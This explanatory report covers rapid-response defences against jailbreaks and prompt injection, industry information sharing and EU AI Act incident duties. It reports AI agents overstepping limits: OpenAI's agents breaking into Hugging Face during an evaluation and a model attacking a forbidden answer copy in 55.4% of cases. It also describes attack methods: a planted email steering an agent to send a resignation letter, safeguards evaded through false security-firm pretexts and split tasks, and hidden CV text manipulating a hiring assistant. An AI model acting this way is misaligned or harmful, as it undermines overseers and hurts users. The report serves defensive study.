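Retraining a detector normally takes many labelled attacks, and a new technique may have supplied only one. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, introduced a method for this situation. Since no defence had withstood every jailbreak, they argued, developers should also learn to spot new ones and repair their defences quickly. Rapid response means updating a defence from a few observed attacks so that it also blocks their variants. It works as follows:

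1. The provider collects one or more successful examples of a technique.
2. A language model studies each example and writes variants that apply the same approach to other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation, and they generated 1,000 variants per technique.
3. Developers train the detector on the examples, the variants and a set of harmless prompts.
4. They adjust the threshold to keep the refusal rate close to what it was before.
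5. They test the detector on fresh attacks that use the technique, and on altered versions of the technique that were not in the training data.

The experiment used six published jailbreak techniques against GPT-4o and two small open models. A version of Llama Guard checked each prompt before it reached the model. The altered versions in the last step differed moderately from the originals. For example, if a technique wrote the harmful request in one code, the altered version used another.

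Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the examples:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | Further training of the existing detector | Best on both familiar and unfamiliar variants |
| Filter rules | A model writes text patterns that match the attacks | Strong on familiar variants, much weaker on unfamiliar ones |
| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier compares prompts by meaning | Also much weaker on unfamiliar variants |
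| Examples in the detector's prompt | The detector sees the five most similar attacks before it decides | Lost less on unfamiliar variants than the filter rules did |
| Defensive text | A model writes a passage to add to each user's prompt | Sometimes did better on unfamiliar variants than on familiar ones |

With one example of each technique, the fine-tuned detector cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on familiar variants and more than 15-fold on unfamiliar ones. The filter rules cut it more than 15-fold on familiar variants, so they are a reasonable stopgap while the detector is being trained.

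The generated variants account for much of the benefit. When Peng and colleagues trained the detector only on repeated copies of the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar variants. With all 1,000 variants per technique, about 1.3% succeeded. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants cut the success rate by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily across the models in between. A provider with limited time should generate more variants before it looks for a better model to write them.

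These results are impressive for a method that needs so few resources, but they cover a limited problem. The unfamiliar variants came from techniques the detector had already seen, so the 15-fold reduction does not apply to an entirely new technique. Nobody tried to evade the updated detector, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may design attacks around it. The low refusal rate is also partly due to the test, because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of conversations.

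Rapid response also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise harmful answers afterwards. *JailbreaksOverTime* uses self-labelling to try to detect such attacks, and *AdaptiveGuard* flags unfamiliar prompts for the same purpose.

### Rapid response in deployed systems

Anthropic adopted the method in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections. These are meant to stop people with basic scientific training from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites Peng and colleagues and sets a goal of reinforcing the classifiers "within days to weeks" of a jailbreak's discovery.

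The company had tested the method on about 16,000 prompts that red-teamers had written against an earlier classifier. It sorted the prompts by date, generated variants of the first half and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is a more realistic test than the original one, since people wrote the later attacks without knowing which earlier ones would become training data. But they were still attacking the old classifier, and people attacking the new one would have tried other things.

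Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours. Putting it into production could add days. Anthropic expects attacks that expose a fundamental weakness to require new kinds of defence, which would take weeks or months.

OpenAI uses a related approach for agents. Fortune (2025) reported that its security chief mentioned "rapid response systems" for blocking attack campaigns when the company launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a "rapid response loop" that generates most of its own examples of attacks. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, rewarding it for successful attacks. This model can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders cannot see, and revise the attack before its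 final attempt. In one case it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter.

OpenAI then trained the agent itself on the new attacks and sent the updated version to all Atlas users. It also uses the findings to improve its monitoring, the agent's instructions and other safeguards, and it can put attacks by real criminals through the same process. Unlike Peng and colleagues, OpenAI tries to find the attacks before anyone else does, and it retrains the agent as well as the defences around it. The announcement includes no success rates or repair times, so it is much weaker evidence than Anthropic's test.

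In September 2026, OpenAI published results for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained against a newer automated attacker called GPT-Red. The model resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own indirect prompt injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that succeeded fell about 18-fold, although other changes between the two models may have contributed.

### Overblocking

The most common side effect of a repair is that the system refuses more harmless requests. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the retrained classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%. Biologists ask such questions, though ordinary users rarely do. Anthropic thought adding harmless biology examples to the training data would probably solve the problem.

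OpenAI accepted a similar trade-off in GPT-6 Astra. In its biology tests, unsafe responses to the most serious prompts fell from 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% with GPT-6 Astra, while wrongful refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. The trade-off is worthwhile if the serious prompts could lead to a weapon, though the people whose harmless prompts are refused don't benefit directly.

Undoing overblocking can be slow. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the list of permitted and forbidden content with advice from specialists, generated new training data from it, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. The August update reduced blocked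 biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People can now ask Fable 5 about their laboratory results, but it still blocks much professional work in virology, toxicology and drug development.

A provider can make a false positive less disruptive by offering a substitute response. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to a less capable Claude model and tells the user, who still gets an answer and knows there may be a mistake to report. If a provider restricts a model without telling users, they are less likely to notice and report mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for the way it had restricted Fable 5's help with developing leading AI models, and decided to make those safeguards visible. The company also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers against new threats.

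Successive versions of a defence can reduce overblocking. The first prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers refused many harmless requests. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that an updated version increased refusals by only 0.38%, and the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues described a year later refused 0.05% of real traffic. Those improvements took many months of redesign, and a provider in the middle of an attack does not have that much time.

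### Narrow fixes and forgotten attacks

A narrow fix blocks the reported attack but leaves similar attacks working. Microsoft had this problem with EchoLeak when it tried to close the attack's routes one by one. The figure of over 99% for Fable 5's new classifier covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report and does not measure how the classifier handles altered versions.

To compensate for narrow fixes, Anthropic keeps what it calls a safety margin by setting its classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, such as looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic argues that most jailbreaks get only a little way past the classifier, so a user who finds one will reach the harmless requests in the margin before anything dangerous. The company can adjust the margin's width, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier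 release. This is a sensible defence against undiscovered techniques, but it depends on blocking harmless requests, and a provider that narrows the margin to please its customers makes small jailbreaks more serious.

Retraining can also make a detector miss attacks it used to catch, because training on new attacks changes the same parameters that it uses to recognise old ones. Tehabsim and colleagues saw a similar effect when their detector became worse at catching other jailbreak families after they added examples of one. Peng and colleagues tested a detector that had examples of all six techniques, so their results do not show how well it would still detect the first technique after a long series of separate updates. The usual precaution is to include old attacks in every round of training.

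*Rapid Poison* (2026) found that the update process is itself open to data poisoning.

### How long users stay exposed

The harm from a technique depends heavily on how long it keeps working. A simple estimate is

successful attacks = attempts per day × success rate × days until repair

Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a day and 40% succeed, which gives 80 successes a day. They will succeed 560 times if the repair takes seven days from the first attack, and 360 times if it takes four and a half.

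The seven days might include three to notice the attack, one to confirm it, half a day to build and test a new detector, and two and a half to put it into production. Building the detector instantly would prevent only 40 successful attacks. Noticing the attack a day and a half sooner and cutting a day from deployment would prevent 200 and reduce the total time to four and a half days. The pattern seems similar at Anthropic, whose new classifier was ready within hours but could take days to reach production. Better training methods may therefore do less for users than better reporting channels and quicker deployment.

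A stopgap can also reduce the number of successful attacks. Suppose that in the faster case, the provider confirms the attack after two and a half days and immediately adds a filter rule that cuts the success rate from 40% to 10%. The attack succeeds 200 times before the rule is added and 40 times in the two days after, for a total of 240 instead of 360.

Few repairs stop every attack. If the new detector leaves a success rate of 2%, four attacks a day still get through. Over 90 days, that adds another 360 successful attacks, as many as got through before the repair. The formula also assumes a steady number of attempts, but attempts can multiply overnight when a technique is published, and attackers may give up after a good repair.

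In 2025 Anthropic predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak against its most heavily protected models would be publicly known and working on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. Ten percent is about 37 days a year, or about seven jailbreaks if each keeps working for five days after it becomes public. The prediction left out jailbreaks that attackers keep secret.

Whether such exposure is acceptable depends on what an attacker can do before it is closed. Anthropic assumes that a person trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so closing each jailbreak within days would keep interrupting the work. It admits that its protection is weaker if someone can quickly get a usable plan and carry it out without the model. Peng and colleagues argue more generally that rapid response suits harm that builds up gradually, but may be inadequate on its own when a single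 answer can do great damage. If an agent can transfer money, one successful injection may empty an account, so the agent needs limits on its tools from the start, however quickly its provider can retrain a detector.

### Turning old attacks into tests

Software developers run regression tests after every change to check that faults they have already repaired have not come back. An AI provider can do the same by saving each confirmed attack, with some of its variants, and running the collection against every new version of the model and its detectors. Each attack needs many runs, since one that works only occasionally could fail every time in a short test by chance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company tested GPT-6 Astra in this way against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

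Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025. It took successful attacks from a bug bounty on an early version of its classifiers and kept those that had drawn out at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. An older system blocked 93.1% of these attacks. It missed about one in fourteen, even though red-teamers had found no universal jailbreak on it in thousands of hours. The version that Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3%.

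A collection of old attacks becomes a less informative test as developers train on it, because the model may learn to resist those attacks and few others. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. GPT-6 Astra refused most of them. However, its lead over earlier models in this test is partly due to OpenAI choosing prompts designed to defeat those earlier models.

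OpenAI also builds its production benchmarks from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, because new models did too well on an older set for it to show much difference. It has retired two sets of prompt injection tests for the same reason. Such tests are still worth running privately, since a sudden drop in a normally near-perfect score would be a clear sign that an update had broken something.

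An incident can also lead to a new evaluation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, the company built a test for the same kind of problem. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding system, where the models had no permission to look. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden copy in 55.4% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had not built training exercises to match this test, so Astra's result is some evidence of a general improvement. The company cautions that the test covers only two planted targets and provides little evidence about other tasks.

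Outside attacks are a useful check on a provider's own collection. OpenAI's internal prompt injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra only 0.21% of the time. Gray Swan also tested the model with 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5% comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one, but at the internal rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks were therefore probably harder for the model to resist than OpenAI's.

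## Warning other organisations

A provider that repairs its defences against a new technique protects only its own users. The technique may also work on a competitor's model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models when Dziemian and colleagues tried them. An attacker whose account Anthropic has blocked can also open one with another company the same day, or download an open-weight model, and use the technique there.

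The main benefit of a warning is that the company receiving it does not have to discover the attack itself. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 80 times a day on each of two services, and each company needs three days to notice it. If the first company warns the second before the attackers reach its service, the second avoids 240 successful attacks, and more if it can update its detector in advance.

Several channels carry such warnings:

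| Channel | Who receives the information | What it contains | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers | Jailbreaks, details of attackers, dangerous capabilities | No published times |
| MITRE's incident-sharing scheme | Approved contributors | Anonymised records of incidents | Depends on when somebody submits a record |
| CVE entry | Everyone | A numbered flaw in a particular product | For EchoLeak, about five months after the private report |
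| Company threat report | Everyone | Case studies of misuse | For the 2025 espionage campaign, about two months after detection |
| Public incident database | Everyone | Summaries of events, mostly from the news | After the event becomes public |

### Sharing between competitors

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws in models (including jailbreaks and data poisoning), threats from particular attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, such as improving a detector, designing an evaluation or preparing for an incident.

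The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks. The Forum also reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements in members' security. But neither document gives the number of warnings, how long they took to arrive or an example of an attack that a warning stopped, so outsiders cannot judge how well the arrangement works.

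The agreement also leaves out most of the industry. Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models are not members, and neither are the many companies that build applications on other companies' models. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of frontier models. The company that sells the recruitment assistant would still depend on its model's developer to pass on any warning.

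The Forum distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of an event that meets set criteria. It argues that near misses and early signs of trouble usually belong in voluntary channels, and that companies will share less if what they tell each other can trigger a duty to report. This is plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and a voluntary channel also lets a company withhold its most embarrassing flaws.

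### Catalogues and government channels

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies and countermeasures. The catalogue gives security teams common names for techniques, so that two companies can tell whether they have seen the same one. It works better as a reference than for urgent warnings, because somebody has to study a technique before MITRE can describe it.

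For more recent cases, MITRE launched an incident-sharing scheme in 2024. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, but only MITRE's trusted contributors receive the anonymised records. According to SecurityWeek, organisations that submit data are considered for membership, which gives them a reason to contribute. Useful records describe the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was discovered (MITRE, 2024). The scheme uses an existing format for cybersecurity data, so security software can read the records. MITRE (2025) planned to speed up sharing in 2025 and to produce vulnerability reports that others could reproduce.

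MITRE also operates CVE, the public list that gives each known software vulnerability its own number. A CVE entry suited EchoLeak, which was a flaw in one company's product. An entry normally names the affected products and versions, so it is much less suitable for a jailbreak that works on a dozen companies' models. There may be models or versions that nobody has tested, and the next update to any of the models could make the entry wrong.

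In the United States, companies can also share information through the government. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that many leading developers already have voluntary arrangements with federal bodies, including CAISI. Established centres also share warnings about cyberattacks within industries. Meserole recommended adapting these channels to AI because building on existing trust is faster than creating new institutions.

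CNAS proposed a clearing house that would test each jailbreak on several companies' models. It could warn a developer outside the Forum that its model was vulnerable without waiting for a competitor to do so. The drawback is that the government would hold a large collection of working attacks.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic began an investigation in mid-September 2025 after one of its automated detection systems flagged suspicious activity. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the activity to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work. At its busiest,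 it made several requests a second, faster than any human operator could.

The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless, and spread the tasks over many accounts. Neither method depends on anything specific to Claude, and Anthropic concluded that other leading models were probably open to the same misuse. It could not check whether the group had used those models, because it sees only how people use Claude.

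Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, described the company's response to the campaign at a congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It collected indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that help others recognise the same attacker, such as the addresses of the attacker's computers. Anthropic took steps to share these with partners, including other AI laboratories with which it had agreements. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

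The public report of 13 November describes each phase of the campaign but contains no indicators of compromise and none of the attackers' prompts. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and that the attackers used standard methods for which detections already exist. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted prompts, code samples and an account of where the model had failed. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without indicators, other organisations could not tell whether the same campaign had hit them.

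Anthropic replied that it had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements, and did not want to publish them. This answers only part of the criticism. Anthropic could notify the victims that appeared in its own logs, but if the group also used another company's model, the victims of those attacks would not appear there. A small manufacturer with no sharing agreement would have had no indicators to check its systems against. Publishing them would also have carried a risk, because attackers who see their own indicators in a report can switch to other computers.

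Anthropic had a stronger reason to withhold the prompts, since another group could have copied them. A description of the false story and the divided tasks is enough for other developers to start looking for the method, and Anthropic could send them working examples privately. Publishing more detail about Claude's failures would have carried less risk. The report mentions that Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented data, but it gives no figures, so readers can't judge how much the errors slowed the attackers.

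Anthropic has continued to publish threat reports, including one in September 2026, and OpenAI publishes similar case studies of accounts it has banned. Google's reports also cover attacks on other companies' systems. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told the House Committee on Homeland Security about malicious programs that use a language model during an attack to write new code or disguise their own. Such reports help readers learn who misuses AI and for what purpose, but they are less useful to an engineer who needs examples to train a detector.

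### What incident databases can show

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event into one entry. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find and sort news articles. Both help people study harm across many companies. A researcher who knows of a technique from the laboratory can look for signs that it has harmed someone, and a deployer can see what has gone wrong with products like its own.

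Both collections depend heavily on news coverage, so they are poor at revealing new techniques. A hidden line in a CV will not reach the news if the employer never notices it. EchoLeak was an important discovery, but it had no known victims, so it was not an incident in the ordinary sense. When journalists do cover an attack, they rarely include the model's version, the safeguards in place or the text of the attack, all of which an engineer needs to reproduce it.

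News coverage can also come late. The press first reported the espionage campaign when Anthropic announced it, two months after detecting it, so a database that relied on news reports could not have warned anyone sooner.

The number of entries is also a poor measure of how common attacks are. If journalists cover one attack in ten this year and one in five next year, the number of entries will double even if the number of attacks stays the same. Journalists may also write dozens of articles about a strange answer from a famous chatbot and none about a technique used to quietly steal data from hundreds of small businesses.

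### Why companies hold back

Competition law restricts what rival companies may tell each other, because sharing commercial information can help them coordinate against their customers. Sharing examples of jailbreaks seems unlikely to cause this problem. Details of an unreleased model's capabilities are more sensitive, and the Forum's agreement may cover them as dangerous capabilities. The Forum has set up legal and technical safeguards for its exchange, but Meserole still asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export-control law. Without that guidance, company lawyers may delay warnings that engineers want to send immediately.

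Customer confidentiality complicates sharing because the evidence of an attack often includes the victim's data. The record of a prompt injection in an email assistant may contain the victim's whole inbox. A company can often remove the private material and share only the injected text, but this takes work, and removing too much may make the attack impossible to reproduce. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies privacy and liability protection for sharing information about cyber threats. In December 2025, a month before the law was due to expire, Representative Shri Thanedar called for a ten-year extension so that companies could rely on it.

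Companies also worry about their reputations. A company that admits to a jailbreak may lose customers to a competitor that has the same flaw but kept quiet. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Anonymous records, like those in MITRE's scheme, reduce this risk but make it harder for recipients to ask follow-up questions or judge how reliable a warning is.

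The most serious objection to sharing a warning is that a recipient may leak it and spread the attack, as can happen with researchers' reports. Keeping the technique secret is also risky, because attackers may already be using it against companies that have not heard of it. Organisations can limit both risks by publishing a general description and giving working examples only to developers who can build a defence. They can also share a defence, such as a filter rule, although a skilled attacker may work out the attack from the rule.

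The Frontier Model Forum cautions that recipients can miss an important warning among many that lack context or have nothing to do with their systems. Sending every warning to every organisation would make this more likely. A short early alert that names the affected kind of product and the likely harm would let recipients start searching their logs without waiting for a full analysis. Details could follow once the sender has confirmed them.

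### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. A version published the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits Sakana AI, for a total of nine governments and nine companies.

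The declaration's signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning, and describe rapid alert systems as essential. The more specific passage is weaker. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, but agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The declaration sets no deadline for alerts, does not define a serious incident and names no organisation to receive them. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration toothless.

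The passage could help with new techniques because it covers "material precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents. A company could therefore use it to justify a warning about a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has yet exploited. Agreement on classification would also be useful, because Anthropic and US officials disagreed about the severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak. But the United States and China have not signed, and only three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) appear on either list.

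## The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

The Paris Call leaves companies free to decide what they share. The EU's AI Act is binding and will require providers of what it calls high-risk systems to monitor their products after sale and to report serious harm to the authorities. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main requirements to December 2027 or August 2028.

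### Which systems are high-risk

Article 6 makes a system high-risk in two situations. The first is when the provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as choosing whom to hire, marking exams, assessing people's credit or controlling borders. The second is when the EU safety laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to check a product, such as a medical device or a lift, and the system is that product or a safety component of it.

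The Digital Omnibus narrowed the second group. Under the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component that only adds convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendment also moved machinery into the product group that includes cars and aircraft, to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

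The recruitment assistant is high-risk because Annex III includes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A provider can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But a system that profiles people never qualifies, and ranking candidates by their CVs almost certainly counts as profiling.

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it is for, not on how easily attackers can hijack it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant affected by EchoLeak, would normally fall outside the high-risk rules even though it can read a company's emails, as would most chatbots and programming agents. The high-risk duties therefore cover only some of the products that attackers target.

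### What conformity assessment settles

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. This process is called a conformity assessment and is defined in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. For recruitment systems, Article 43 lets the provider carry out the assessment itself. Some biometric systems and many Annex I products need an assessment by an outside body, which the Act calls a notified body.

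The assessment determines whether a particular design may go on sale. It can show that the provider considered known and foreseeable attacks and reasonably protected the system against them. Techniques invented later may still defeat those protections, so the Act adds duties that continue for as long as the system is in use.

### When the duties begin

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone begin to apply |
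| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | The main requirements apply to Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The main requirements apply to Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

The main requirements are in Articles 6 to 27, except for one paragraph about guidelines. The Omnibus changed when Articles 9, 12, 15, 19, 20 and 26 apply, but not their wording.

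Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can go on selling identical copies for years, although few AI products stay unchanged for long.

Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, are not among the postponed provisions. In a December 2025 presentation to national officials, circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission said that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply but bind nobody. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, likewise gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation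 on artificial intelligence*, published after the amendments.

Law firms describe the timetable more generally. Reed Smith lists the Annex III high-risk rules among those that do not apply yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that everything the Omnibus did not delay applies from 2 August 2026. Taken literally, that would include Articles 72 and 73, but its table of deadlines does not list either duty as already in force. By contrast, *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, reports that both articles have applied since August 2026 to providers of many Annex I products.

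The Commission's reading is more convincing, because Article 72 requires providers to check that their systems still meet requirements that do not yet apply to anyone. The exemption for older systems also supports this reading, because it covers the Act's rules generally, including Articles 72 and 73. However, the Commission gave its reading when the Omnibus was still a proposal, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. A provider that starts monitoring now is protected if the Commission is wrong and loses little otherwise.

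### The duties that continue after sale

Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life. Before sale, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. After sale, it must also evaluate any risks that its monitoring reveals. The provider of the recruitment assistant does not have to predict an entirely new technique, but it must add the technique to its risk assessment after learning of it.

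Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. The article lists data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, but not prompt injection. Prompt injection through hidden text in a CV still fits the general wording, because the applicant is a third party who alters the assistant's output. It is less clear whether the wording covers jailbreaks, since a recruiter who jailbreaks their employer's assistant is an authorised user.

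Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but sets no acceptable success rate for attacks. A provider whose assistant resists 90% of known injections and one whose assistant resists 99% could both argue that they comply. "Appropriate" cannot mean immune, because Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the 12 published defences they tested, and requiring immunity would therefore keep nearly every product based on a language model off the market.

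Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, including those that help identify risks and support monitoring after sale. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer's logs.

Model developers usually keep business customers' prompts for 30 days, much less than the six months required by Article 19. Article 19 does not require the developer of the model inside the recruitment assistant to keep prompts longer, because that developer is not the assistant's provider. The application provider has to keep its own records. Article 12 does not list prompts, tool calls or detector scores for recruitment systems, so a provider could keep a log for six months and still lack the text that contained the attack.

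The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider actively and systematically collects data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and evaluates whether it still complies with the Act. Security is one of the Act's requirements, so this includes checking whether the system still resists attacks. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and the provider must follow a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

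Participants in NIST's workshops found that companies lacked an incentive to monitor, and Article 72 gives them one. But it does not require a provider to run a bug bounty, search forums for jailbreaks or measure how many attacks its detectors miss. The monitoring only has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so a provider could comply mainly by tracking accuracy and complaints. Neither would reveal most prompt injections.

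Under Article 26, the employer, as the deployer, must also monitor the assistant according to the provider's instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If the employer has reason to think the assistant presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the assistant.

Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk in the sense just described, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities. These duties can apply before anyone is harmed, so Article 20 is more useful than Article 73 for catching new techniques early.

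A provider may depend on the model's developer for a repair. The amended Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. A good contract would require the developer to warn the provider of new adversarial techniques and announce model updates in advance. The law does not specify either term, so a small software company may have to accept whatever the developer offers.

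### When an event becomes a serious incident

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets out when the provider has to report one.

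| Event | When to report | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | As soon as the provider establishes a causal link, or that one is reasonably likely | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Death of a person | As soon as the provider or deployer establishes or suspects a causal link | 10 days after becoming aware of it |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Immediately | 2 days after becoming aware of it |
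| Widespread infringement | Immediately | 2 days after becoming aware of it |

These are maximum periods. A provider that already knows its system probably caused a death should not wait until the tenth day. It can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

A widespread infringement is, broadly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, it has to be reported within two days only if it is also a serious incident.

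Providers normally report an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in each country where the incident occurred. A provider that developed both the system and its underlying model usually reports to the Commission's AI Office instead. The recruitment assistant's provider uses another company's model, so it would report to national authorities. OpenAI would report to the AI Office if it sold a recruitment system built on its own model.

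Under Article 73, providers in sectors with equivalent reporting rules have to report only infringements of fundamental rights. The draft guidance applies this to electricity, water and other critical infrastructure, where EU cybersecurity law already requires an early warning within 24 hours. A provider would then report an attack that shuts down a power station only under cybersecurity law. But another passage of the draft treats an irreversible disruption reported under cybersecurity law as a serious incident under the AI Act too. The final version needs to make clear whether the provider must report such a disruption under both laws.

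### One technique, two outcomes

Suppose an Irish provider starts selling the recruitment assistant in January 2028, after the main requirements have begun to apply. The assistant ranks all the applications for a job together. On 1 March, a researcher reports that hidden text in one CV can change how the assistant treats the others. The provider confirms that the attack works, then searches its logs for the researcher's wording and finds no sign that anyone has used it.

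On 10 March, a German employer reports that the assistant has rejected several well-qualified applicants from one ethnic minority. CVs submitted by a staffing agency contained hidden text. By 14 March, the provider has searched for reworded versions of the text and rerun the rankings with and without it. The tests show that the attack excluded 600 applicants at 20 German employers because of their ethnicity. Two days later, the provider finds that the same thing has been happening in France and Spain.

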